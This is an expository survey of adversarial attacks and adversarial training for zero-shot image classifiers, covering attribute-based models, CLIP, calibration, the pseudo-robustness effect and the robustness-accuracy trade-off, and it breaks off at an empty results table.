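# Adversarial robustness and transfer to unseen classes in zero-shot learning

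## Zero-shot classification, adversarial examples and adversarial training

In zero-shot learning, a classifier must recognise classes that had no labelled images in its training data. It uses a description of each new class instead, such as a list of visible features or an English phrase. Classes with labelled training images are called seen classes, and the others are called unseen classes. The approach is attractive when labelled images are scarce, which can happen because a species is rare, a product is new, or labelling costs money.

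Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to stay correct when someone slightly alters an image to cause an error. Ordinary image classifiers perform badly on such images. The standard remedy is adversarial training, which means training the classifier on images altered in this way. The resulting classifier can lose accuracy on unaltered images and some of its ability to recognise unseen classes. Since 2019, researchers have tried to make classifiers robust without losing that ability.

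### Recognising a class from its description

Experts draw up a list of attributes and score every class on each one. For example, *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (Peng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses "horse-like" and "stripes" as attributes of a zebra. Scoring each class once, rather than every image, keeps the labour small. The resulting vector of scores is the class prototype, written $\phi(y)$ for a class $y$.

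The image needs a vector too. A neural network, usually one with earlier training on a large photo collection, turns the image $x$ into an image embedding $\theta(x)$, a list of numbers that summarises what the picture contains. A score then measures how well the image fits the class. The commonest form in the older literature is bilinear, as Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, set out in their comparison of the methods of the time:

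$$F(x,y;W)=\theta(x)^{\top}\,W\,\phi(y)$$

Here $W$ is a matrix that the model learns. Xian and colleagues used embeddings of 2,048 numbers, so for a dataset with 85 attributes $W$ has 2,048 rows and 85 columns. Multiplying $\theta(x)^{\top}$ by $W$ gives 85 numbers, which one can read as the image's scores on the attributes. Their dot product with the prototype is large when the scores match the class's attributes. The classifier computes $F$ for every candidate class and picks the class with the highest value.

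Training adjusts $W$ using only images of seen classes. ALE (attribute label embedding), a method that recurs in work on robustness, uses a ranking loss that penalizes any wrong class whose score comes within a set margin of the right class's score. In *A Deep Dive into Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2020) chose ALE for what was possibly the first benchmark of attacks on zero-shot classifiers because it transfers knowledge between classes directly. Many later methods generate artificial images or features for the unseen classes, which turns the task into ordinary supervised learning.

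The formula takes the class prototype as an input, so it can also be applied to classes outside the training set. Adding a class after training requires one new prototype vector and one more score.

Newer attribute models keep this scheme but split the calculation into two explicit steps. The three models that Peng and colleagues attacked predict an attribute vector from the image, then compare it with each prototype by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions.

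CLIP, a model from OpenAI, does without the attribute list. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two networks together, an image encoder and a text encoder, on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs, raised the cosine similarity between every image and its own text, and lowered the similarity between every image and all the other texts. To classify an image, one puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}" and encodes the result. In the notation of *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), where $p(y_i)$ is the filled-in template for class $y_i$, the rule is

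$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{i}\ \cos\big(f_{\text{img}}(x),\,f_{\text{text}}(p(y_i))\big)$$

Text embeddings have replaced attribute vectors as class prototypes. Putting the class name in a text template raised accuracy by 1.3 points on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, partly because a bare word can be ambiguous. For example, "crane" names both a bird class and a machine class in ImageNet.

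CLIP turns its similarities into probabilities by dividing them by a small number $\tau$, the temperature, and applying the softmax function:

$$p(i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos_j/\tau)}$$

Radford and colleagues capped the scaling factor $1/\tau$ at 100. At that value, a difference of 0.01 between two cosines multiplies the odds of one class against the other by about 2.7, so small movements of the image embedding can change the class probabilities substantially.

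The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on all of them. In computer vision, "zero-shot" had usually referred to unseen categories of object, but Radford and colleagues used it more loosely, for unseen datasets. CLIP's 400 million captioned training images surely include common categories such as zebras. For a pretrained model like CLIP, "unseen" can therefore only mean absent from the later training being discussed.

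### Standard and generalized tests

In standard zero-shot learning, every test image belongs to an unseen class, and the classifier chooses only among the unseen classes. This is unrealistic because the seen classes are often the most common in the real world. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, argued for a harder setting, generalized zero-shot learning, in which an image may come from a seen or an unseen class and the classifier must choose among all classes.

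Their results show that classifying unseen classes is much harder when seen classes are also options. On a dataset of animals, one method classified 73.4% of images correctly when choosing among only the ten unseen classes. When the 40 seen classes were added, its accuracy on the same unseen classes fell to 0.4%, with nearly every image of an unseen animal assigned to a seen class. Its accuracy on seen classes stayed at 81.0%.

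The cause is a bias in the scores. Training teaches the model to give high scores to seen classes on their own images, and it includes no images of unseen classes on which those scores ought to be low. If horses are seen and zebras are not, nothing in training has pushed down the score for "horse" on a picture of a zebra. Chao and colleagues proposed a blunt correction, known as calibration, which subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the score of every seen class before the comparison:

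$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{c}\ \big[f_c(x)-\gamma\,\mathbb{1}(c\ \text{is seen})\big]$$

Here $f_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a seen class and 0 otherwise. Setting $\gamma=0$ leaves the bias unchanged. A very large $\gamma$ rules out the seen classes, which restores the standard setting, and a very negative $\gamma$ rules out the unseen classes. Each value in between gives one accuracy for seen classes and another for unseen classes. Plotting these pairs gives a curve, and some authors report the area under it to avoid depending on a single choice of $\gamma$.

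Two conventions for measuring accuracy come from Xian and colleagues. The first is to compute accuracy separately for each class and then average over classes. In one of their datasets the horse has 1,645 images and the mole has 100, so an average over images would give horses sixteen times the weight of moles. The second is to combine the accuracy on seen classes, $S$, with that on unseen classes, $U$, by their harmonic mean:

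$$H=\frac{2\,S\,U}{S+U}$$

The harmonic mean stays low unless both numbers are high. For example, on that same dataset ALE scored 62.5% in the standard setting, but in the generalized setting it scored 81.8% on seen classes and 14.0% on unseen ones. The harmonic mean of the last two figures is 23.9%, about half their ordinary average of 47.9%.

Most experiments on attribute-based models use the same three photo datasets. AWA2 (Animals with Attributes 2) covers animals, CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds) covers bird species, and SUN covers types of scene.

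| Dataset | Classes | Seen | Unseen | Attributes | Images | Images per class (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA2 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 85 | 37,322 | 746 |
| CUB | 200 | 150 | 50 | 312 | 11,788 | 59 |
| SUN | 717 | 645 | 72 | 102 | 14,340 | 20 |

CUB is difficult because its birds look much alike, and SUN because it has very few pictures of each scene. AWA2 has plenty of pictures, but Yucel and colleagues consider it the harder case for generalizing to unseen classes because it has few classes to learn from.

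Dividing the classes into seen and unseen requires care. Xian and colleagues noticed that in the older division of the animal data, six of the ten "unseen" classes were among the 1,000 ImageNet classes used to train the image network. They made a new division without that overlap, and ALE's accuracy on AWA2 dropped from 80.3% to 62.5%. The new test classes may be harder, which would explain part of the drop, but all the methods had been more accurate on the overlapping classes. Later work generally uses the new division.

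### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Croce and Hein (2020) define this formally in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Let $x$ be an image that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$. Another valid image $z$ is adversarial if the classifier assigns it to a class other than $c$ and the distance from $x$ to $z$ is at most $\epsilon$.

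The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The usual distance for images is the largest change to any pixel value, written $\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty$. Digital images commonly store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers write the budget as a fraction of 255. A budget of 2/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by up to two steps, which a person would hardly notice.

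This can defeat a zero-shot classifier. Suppose, for example, that zebras and giraffes are both unseen classes and that a model uses just three attributes: hooves, stripes and spots. The zebra's prototype is (1, 1, 0) and the giraffe's is (1, 0, 1). The score of a class is the dot product of its prototype with the attribute scores the model computes from the image. The image shows a zebra in poor light.

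| | Hooves | Stripes | Spots | Zebra score | Giraffe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.46 | **1.42** | 1.36 |
| After the attack | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.38 | **1.40** |

Shifting two attribute scores by 0.04 each has changed the answer to "giraffe". The score for hooves is high and correct, but it doesn't help because it adds the same amount to both classes. The answer depends only on the stripes score minus the spots score, which was originally 0.06, so an attacker who can shift each score by more than 0.03 can change the answer.

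An invisible change to an image's pixels can shift the attribute scores by a large amount. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why using a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes every value by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average size of a weight. This shift grows with $n$, so it can be large even when $\epsilon$ is tiny.

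An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Suppose that the stripes score minus the spots score is a linear function of these values, each scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each value by up to 1/255 can then erase the lead of 0.06 if the average absolute weight exceeds about 0.0001. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to work, and their attack, based on that assumption, succeeded against many kinds of network.

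Three attacks account for most of the results in this field.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, changes every pixel value by the full budget in a single step, in whichever direction raises the model's loss: $x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of the same kind and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget.
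- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that choose their own step size, a third gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs.

Robust accuracy, the accuracy that remains under attack, depends on the attack used. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. PGD, for example, can fail because the step size is badly chosen or because the model is so confident that the gradient of its loss rounds to zero. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten points. AutoAttack remains a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Robust accuracy measured only with FGSM or a short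 run of PGD is best read as an upper limit.

### Adversarial training

If the trouble is that training images never include the harmful perturbations, one can put them in. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this idea the form that nearly all later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

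In this formula, $\theta$ is the parameters of the model (not the image embedding), $L$ is the loss, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled training images. Ordinary training uses the same expression without the max.

The attacker solves the inner maximization, which holds the model fixed and finds the perturbation within the budget that maximizes the loss on an image. The defender solves the outer minimization, which finds parameters that keep even this worst-case loss small. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch, the training program runs a few steps of PGD on each image against the current model, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images with their original labels. It has to compute new perturbations each time because the old ones target an earlier version of the model.

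Adding random noise during training cannot replace the inner search for adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. After ordinary training, their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or higher, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. The effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker's changes all push the network's output in the same direction.

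If no perturbation within the budget gives a high loss, no attack within the budget can succeed. This guarantee depends on solving the inner maximization, but PGD finds only a local maximum, and the global maximum might be higher. Mądry and colleagues had no proof against this, but they had fairly good evidence. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme values. They also found that a robust network needs considerably more capacity than one that only classifies clean images. Their best model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 46% accurate under the strongest attacks they tried.

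Adversarial training extends to zero-shot classification with only a change of loss. $L$ is computed from the scores of the seen classes for an attribute model, and from the similarities between an image and the texts for the classes in the training set for CLIP. Because CLIP is already trained, the procedure starts from its existing parameters and is called adversarial fine-tuning. It usually updates only the image encoder.

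In both cases the labelled images all belong to seen classes. The inner maximization finds perturbations that make the model confuse one seen class with another, and the outer minimization trains the model to classify the perturbed images correctly. If zebra and giraffe are unseen classes, the objective doesn't include perturbations that make the model mistake a zebra for a giraffe, so any robustness to them has to be a by-product of training on seen classes.

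That leaves two aims to balance, robustness (correct answers on perturbed images) and transfer (accuracy that carries over from seen classes to unseen ones). Work on adversarial attacks also uses "transfer" in a different sense, for an attack that succeeds on a model other than the one it was built for. *ATZSL* (2019) was the first attempt at both aims in one model, and it left a large difference on unseen classes between accuracy on clean images and on adversarial ones. The difference is still large. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) report accuracy of 59.6% on clean images and 35.1% under attack at a budget of 2/255, averaged over ImageNet, which they used for fine-tuning, and 15 datasets that they did not.

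## What small perturbations do to undefended zero-shot classifiers

An undefended attribute model loses most of its accuracy to perturbations that a person would hardly notice. Yucel and colleagues ran three attacks on ALE, the bilinear model described earlier, using images from AWA2, CUB and SUN. They found that accuracy on attacked images can be a misleading measure of a weak model's robustness.

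### Why a weak model can look robust

In the generalized setting, ALE was 78.8% accurate on seen classes in clean AWA2 images but only 15.3% accurate on unseen ones. Under attack, accuracy fell less on the unseen classes than on the seen ones. Yucel and colleagues concluded that this apparent robustness was illusory, and later named it the pseudo-robustness effect.

The illusion arises because some attacks correct wrong answers. An attack designed to find the smallest effective change tends to push an image across the nearest decision boundary. If the model had misclassified the image, the right class may lie on the other side. The definition of an adversarial example given earlier excludes such cases because it starts from a correctly classified image, but they still add to the accuracy on the attacked test set.

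A little algebra shows how large the effect can be. Let $a$ be the model's clean accuracy, $r$ the share of right answers that the attack ruins, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it happens to correct. The accuracy after the attack is

$$a'=a(1-r)+(1-a)\,c$$

If an attack made 80% of right answers wrong and 5% of wrong answers right, for seen and unseen classes alike, accuracy on the seen classes of AWA2 would fall by about four fifths, from 78.8% to 16.8%. Accuracy on the unseen classes would fall by only about half, from 15.3% to 7.3%, and more than half of that 7.3% would be wrong answers that the attack happened to correct. The unseen classes would therefore look more robust even though $r$ and $c$ were the same for both groups.

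Yucel and colleagues found that unseen classes were more vulnerable to attack than seen classes, a difference that accuracy figures alone did not show. They tabulated how often predictions changed from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong class to another. For images of unseen classes, attacks turned right predictions wrong more often and wrong predictions right less often than for images of seen classes.

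### Ordinary image damage

If the illusion arises because attacks are aimed at the nearest boundary, image damage that isn't aimed at any boundary should not produce it. Yucel, Cinbis and Duygulu (2022) tested this in *How Robust are Discriminatively Trained Zero-Shot Learning Models?* by applying 15 kinds of image corruption, at five levels of severity, to the same three datasets. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as a change of contrast.

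Corruptions did a lot of harm. In the standard setting, noise removed up to 60% of ALE's clean accuracy on CUB and SUN, and in the generalized setting it removed up to 75% of the harmonic mean on SUN. Brightness changes did the least harm. Unlike adversarial perturbations, many of these corruptions are easy to see.

Out of 75 combinations of corruption and severity, only one raised ALE's standard accuracy on a dataset, and by less than 0.1 points. Individual wrong answers did turn into right ones, but less often than under attack and never in numbers that mattered. Without those corrections, the weakness of the unseen classes is visible in the ordinary accuracy figures, at least on AWA2:

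| Corruption of AWA2 images | Right answers ruined, unseen classes | Right answers ruined, seen classes | Wrong answers corrected, unseen classes | Wrong answers corrected, seen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 75% | 38% | 2% | 18% |
| Digital | 64% | 30% | 3% | 16% |
| Weather | 60% | 33% | 3% | 16% |
| Blur | 79% | 54% | 3% | 14% |

Yucel and colleagues give a plausible explanation for the high correction rates for seen classes. When ALE misclassifies an image of a seen class, the correct class is often a close second, so almost any perturbation can move it into first place. For an image of an unseen class, the correct class usually ranks much lower. On CUB and SUN, the perturbations harmed seen and unseen classes about equally. AWA2 has far more training images per class, which the authors suspect deepens the imbalance between seen and unseen classes.

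The 2022 study also included a stronger model, LFGAA, which retrains the image network and uses attention to find the attributes. Corruptions hurt it less than they hurt ALE, but it again did worse on unseen classes than on seen ones in nearly every test.

### Three early defences and their price

The 2020 benchmark included three defences, none of which is adversarial training. Label smoothing discourages overconfident scores by changing the training target for the right class from 1 to 0.9 and dividing the remaining 0.1 among the other classes. Spatial smoothing blurs the test image over 3×3-pixel windows. Total variance minimization rebuilds the test image so that neighbouring pixels differ less, to try to remove the perturbation along with the fine detail.

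Label smoothing modestly lowered ALE's standard accuracy on clean images, from 54.5% to 52.2% on CUB, from 57.4% to 55.2% on SUN and from 62.0% to 60.6% on AWA2. In the generalized setting, the harmonic mean fell by 4.3 points on CUB and by 1.8 on SUN, but rose by 1.1 on AWA2, where accuracy improved slightly on unseen classes and fell on seen ones.

The two smoothing methods alter every test image, so they can destroy useful detail in unattacked ones. On corrupted AWA2 images, spatial smoothing removed a further 3.5% to 7.5% of the clean accuracy in the standard setting, depending on the kind of corruption. Total variance minimization did somewhat less damage and helped against noise on CUB and SUN, but on AWA2 images with weather effects it removed about 10% of the harmonic mean.

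All three defences worked relatively well against the attacks. But when an attack had turned a wrong answer into a right one, a defence that removed the perturbation brought the wrong answer back, so a working defence could lower accuracy on an attacked test set. This is another reason to count only the images that a model classifies correctly before the attack.

The 2022 study added two training methods designed for corrupted images. One of them, ANT, resembles adversarial training. A second network learns to generate the noise that most harms the classifier, while the classifier trains on the noisy images. ANT gave the best protection against corruptions. It also made ALE better at balancing seen and unseen classes, raising its clean harmonic mean on AWA2 from 25.7% to 31.6%. But the model became worse at telling unseen classes apart, and its standard accuracy on them fell from 62.0% to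 55.1% on AWA2 and from 54.5% to 48.9% on CUB.

### Attacks on calibrated models

ALE is an old and weak model, so its results might not apply to better ones. Peng and colleagues attacked three recent attribute models, each built on a different kind of image network. ReZSL, from *Rebalanced Zero-shot Learning* (2022), uses a ResNet-101 and an attention mechanism that focuses on the part of the image relevant to each attribute. PSVMA uses a vision transformer. ZeroMamba (Hou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a state space model, a type of network that reads the image as a sequence of patches. On clean AWA2 images, the three reached harmonic means between 71.0% and 76.5%, about three times ALE's.

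The main attack was PGD with one, five or ten steps. One step had little effect, lowering standard accuracy by at most 3.7 points, for ReZSL on SUN. Five steps reduced accuracy to zero or nearly zero. ReZSL fell from 68.0% to 0.0% on AWA2, from 79.4% to 0.0% on CUB and from 63.1% to 0.0% on SUN. PSVMA also fell to 0.0% on all three datasets, and ZeroMamba fell to 0.1% on one and 0.0% on the other two.

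Peng and colleagues describe their perturbations as imperceptible but don't state a budget. They write that the step size is often the budget divided by the number of steps. If they set it that way, the one-step attack used the full budget, much like FGSM, and it is hard to see why it lowered ReZSL's score on AWA2 by only 0.8 points when five steps of the same total size lowered it by 68. A fixed step size, so that more steps meant a larger perturbation, would fit the results better. Without the budget, one can't place the perturbations on the 255 scale or compare the results directly with those from 2020.

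In the generalized setting, ReZSL's accuracy on AWA2 after five steps was 0.0% on the seen classes but still 37.5% on the unseen classes. One would expect the reverse from a model trained only on seen classes. The cause is calibration, in which the classifier subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the score of every seen class.

On clean AWA2 images, ReZSL worked best with $\gamma=3.8$. Cosines can differ by at most 2, so the scores here must be cosines multiplied by the scaling factor that ReZSL learns. As an example with invented scores, suppose again that horses are a seen class and zebras an unseen one, and that the image shows a horse.

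1. On the clean image, the score is 12 for "horse" and 7 for "zebra". After subtraction "horse" has 8.2, and the answer is right.
2. The attack lowers "horse" to 9 and raises "zebra" to 7.5. "Horse" is still ahead on the raw scores.
3. Subtracting 3.8 leaves "horse" with 5.2, so the classifier answers "zebra".
4. With $\gamma=0.8$ instead, "horse" would keep 8.2 and win.

The same subtraction helps the correct class when the image shows a zebra, which is an unseen class. The attack may raise the raw score for "horse" above that for "zebra", but subtracting 3.8 from the "horse" score can put "zebra" back on top. A value of $\gamma$ chosen for clean images therefore makes images of seen classes easier to attack and images of unseen classes harder to attack.

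Peng and colleagues checked this by keeping the attacked images and choosing a new $\gamma$. These are the results for ReZSL on AWA2:

| Images | $\gamma$ | Unseen classes | Seen classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.8 | 61.1% | 84.8% | 71.0% |
| Class attack, 5 steps | 3.8 | 37.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same images, recalibrated | 0.8 | 31.5% | 35.9% | 33.6% |
| Bias attack, 5 steps, recalibrated | -0.2 | 5.9% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

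The second and third rows use the same images and model. Lowering $\gamma$ recovered 35.9% of the seen-class images but reduced performance on the unseen classes by six points. Peng and colleagues describe this as recalibrating towards the unseen classes, but a lower $\gamma$ favours the seen ones, as the table shows.

They call the original attack's success "spurious" because the accuracy of zero holds only at one value of $\gamma$. This is a fair warning about the harmonic mean, which drops to zero whenever either accuracy does, but it understates how vulnerable the models are. Even with the best $\gamma$, ReZSL lost more than half of its harmonic mean on AWA2. On CUB it fell from 72.9% on clean images to 17.4%, and on SUN from 39.2% to 4.6%. This $\gamma$ was also selected for working best on the attacked test images. A defender would have to choose it without knowing the correct labels,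 and an attacker could then adapt to that choice.

When an attack leaves ReZSL with 0.0% in the standard setting, another unseen class outscores the right one on practically every unseen-class image. Calibration changes only the scores of seen classes, so it can't correct these errors. The same attacked images would still be misclassified in the generalized setting at every value of $\gamma$, and the harmonic mean would be about zero. The recovery to 33.6% was possible only because the attack in the generalized setting could also push images into seen classes, and often did. An attack aimed only at other unseen classes would have prevented that recovery.

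### An attack on the bias itself

Peng and colleagues chose a different way to defeat recalibration. Their class-bias enhancing attack ignores the image's label. It perturbs the image so as to raise the average cosine similarity to the seen classes and lower the average similarity to the unseen ones. If $\tilde{t}$ is the predicted attribute vector scaled to length 1, and $t_c$ is the prototype of class $c$ scaled in the same way, the attack maximizes

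$$L_{CB}=\tilde{t}^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{c\ \text{seen}}t_c-\frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{c\ \text{unseen}}t_c\Big)$$

where $n_s$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of seen and unseen classes. One might expect this to ruin only the unseen classes and leave the seen ones intact. It ruined both, and the formula suggests why. The vector in brackets does not depend on the image, so the attack pulls the attribute predictions for all images in one direction. The closer it gets to its goal, the more a whale and a fox come to look alike to the classifier, and subtracting a constant can't separate images whose scores are nearly the same.

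The next table gives the harmonic mean on AWA2 for all three models, with five-step attacks.

| Model | Clean | Class attack, original $\gamma$ | Class attack, best $\gamma$ | Bias attack, best $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReZSL | 71.0% | 0.0% | 33.6% | 4.1% |
| PSVMA | 76.5% | 0.0% | 33.0% | 8.7% |
| ZeroMamba | 73.0% | 0.3% | 7.1% | 5.9% |

ZeroMamba is the exception. The class attack had already removed nearly all its accuracy on both groups, so recalibration had little to recover. Hou and colleagues define this model's class scores as plain cosines with no scaling factor, so a useful $\gamma$ would be small. The printed values all lie between -0.1 and 0.1, and rounding to one decimal hides the differences between them. The search itself seems to have used finer steps, because on SUN, for example, two rows with a printed $\gamma$ of 0.0 for the same one-step attack have different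 accuracies. The poor recovery is therefore probably real and not the result of a coarse search.

Adding steps to the class attack did not always do more harm to a recalibrated model. On AWA2, ReZSL's best harmonic mean rose from 33.6% after five steps to 37.4% after ten, and PSVMA's rose from 33.0% to 39.3%. The extra steps presumably widened a lead that changing $\gamma$ could cancel.

### Where the changed answers go

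The two studies seem to disagree about whether attacks push predictions toward seen or unseen classes. In the 2020 benchmark, when an attack changed ALE's prediction, the new prediction was usually a seen class. In the 2025 study, accuracy on seen classes vanished first, and attacked images were misclassified as unseen classes.

Calibration accounts for much of this. Yucel and colleagues describe no calibration term, and their accuracies on clean AWA2 images, 78.8% for seen classes and 15.3% for unseen ones, are typical of an uncalibrated model. Chao and colleagues had found the same imbalance in all five uncalibrated methods they tested on animal images. In an uncalibrated model, the nearest rival to any answer is likely to be a seen class. ReZSL and PSVMA, by contrast, penalize every seen class, so an attack can easily change the prediction to an unseen one. Recalibration tests this explanation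 directly because it changes only $\gamma$. As the explanation predicts, lowering $\gamma$ from 2.8 to 0.2 for PSVMA on AWA2 raised accuracy on attacked seen-class images from 0.0% to 36.6% and reduced it on attacked unseen-class images from 35.4% to 30.1%.

Another reason for the first study's result is that most classes are seen classes. If changed answers landed on the other classes at random, about 80% would go to seen classes on AWA2, 75% on CUB and 90% on SUN. For corrupted images in the 2022 study, the actual shares were 74% to 83% on CUB and 84% to 90% on SUN, which is close to random. AWA2 was the only dataset where seen classes received clearly more than their random share, at 88% to 96%. Yucel and colleagues report that attacks produced similar trends.

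In both studies, measured accuracy fell further on seen classes than on unseen ones. The pseudo-robustness effect caused this for ALE, and the handicap caused most of it for ReZSL and PSVMA. The unseen classes were not harder to attack in either case. A complete test would run ALE with and without calibration under one attack and record which class each changed answer moves to, which neither study did.

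### Attacks on the predicted attributes

These models predict attributes before they choose a class, so an attacker can also target the attributes. *Zero-Shot Attribute Attacks on Fine-Grained Recognition Models*, an earlier paper, builds universal perturbations (single patterns that work on many images) from attributes. These perturbations did more damage than ordinary universal ones on three datasets of similar-looking classes.

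Peng and colleagues tested two attacks on the predicted attributes. The first pushes the attributes as far as possible from their original values, whatever happens to the predicted class. For ReZSL on the unseen classes of AWA2, ten steps raised the mean squared error of the attributes from 0.0160 to 0.0441. The second attack also requires the predicted class to stay the same, and it raised the error only to 0.0221. They call the second attack much more powerful because it is harder to notice, though in their measurements it distorts the attributes far less. It could still matter where people use the attributes to explain a prediction, because the attribute error would rise by about 40% with no change in the predicted class.

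## Why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images even when every test class appears in training. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) compared training methods on CIFAR-10. After ordinary training, a network classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 0.8% under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy to 87.3%.

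Researchers disagree about what causes the eight-point loss in accuracy. Some argue that it is unavoidable because no classifier can be both robust and fully accurate on the data. Others blame a shortage of training data, in which case the loss should shrink as datasets grow. Still others blame current training methods and argue that better ones would avoid the loss. More than one of these explanations can be true, since each may account for part of the loss.

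### Features that an attacker can reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that the loss of accuracy is inherent. It uses a simple classification problem in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1.

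Suppose $p=0.95$, $d=900$ and $\eta=0.1$. A single weak feature is nearly useless, because its sign matches the label only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has a mean of $0.1y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{900}$, or about 0.033. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for clean accuracy will therefore rely on this average rather than the strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time.

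If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2, shifting each weak feature by that amount against the label moves the mean of their average from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$. The average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.2 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without the attack.

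One might hope that a cleverer combination of the features would do better. Tsipras and colleagues proved that it can't. If a classifier of any kind has a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ on this distribution, then against an attacker with a budget $\epsilon\ge 2\eta$,

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p=0.95$, robust accuracy can be at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

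Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack conflict on inputs where the strong feature indicates one class and the weak features indicate the other. In clean data, this happens in the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong, so the classifier should follow the weak features. The attack makes the weak features look as if they came from the opposite class, so the classifier should then follow the strong feature, which is right in 95% of cases. The classifier can't tell the two situations apart, so it needs one rule for both. Following the strong feature in these conflicts gains 19 times as much accuracy under attack as it loses on clean data, but a classifier with nearly perfect clean accuracy can hardly ever do so.

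More data would not help, because the theorem applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. But it holds only when a strong feature is sometimes wrong and the budget is at least twice the mean of the weak features. With a budget of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the average of the weak features would still be right 93% of the time under attack. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, therefore says that the trade-off exists for some distributions, not all.

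Tsipras and colleagues looked for such features in real images, using linear classifiers on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that had little correlation with the label, while adversarial training gave them none. The team also obtained a robust classifier without adversarial training by using only the pixels with a fairly strong correlation. Adding more weakly correlated pixels then raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness, as the model predicts. This is good evidence for linear classifiers on digits, but weaker evidence for deep networks on photographs.

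### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors of a classifier under attack into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across its decision boundary within the perturbation budget. The boundary error equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy if the attack finds every adversarial example.

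Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term of the TRADES loss is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second compares the classifier's output on a clean image with its output on a perturbed copy, and lowering it pushes the decision boundary away from the images. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, much as *ATZSL* weights clean loss against adversarial loss for zero-shot classification. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues uses only the loss on perturbed images.

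Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of about 8/255. Converting their accuracies into errors gives:

| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
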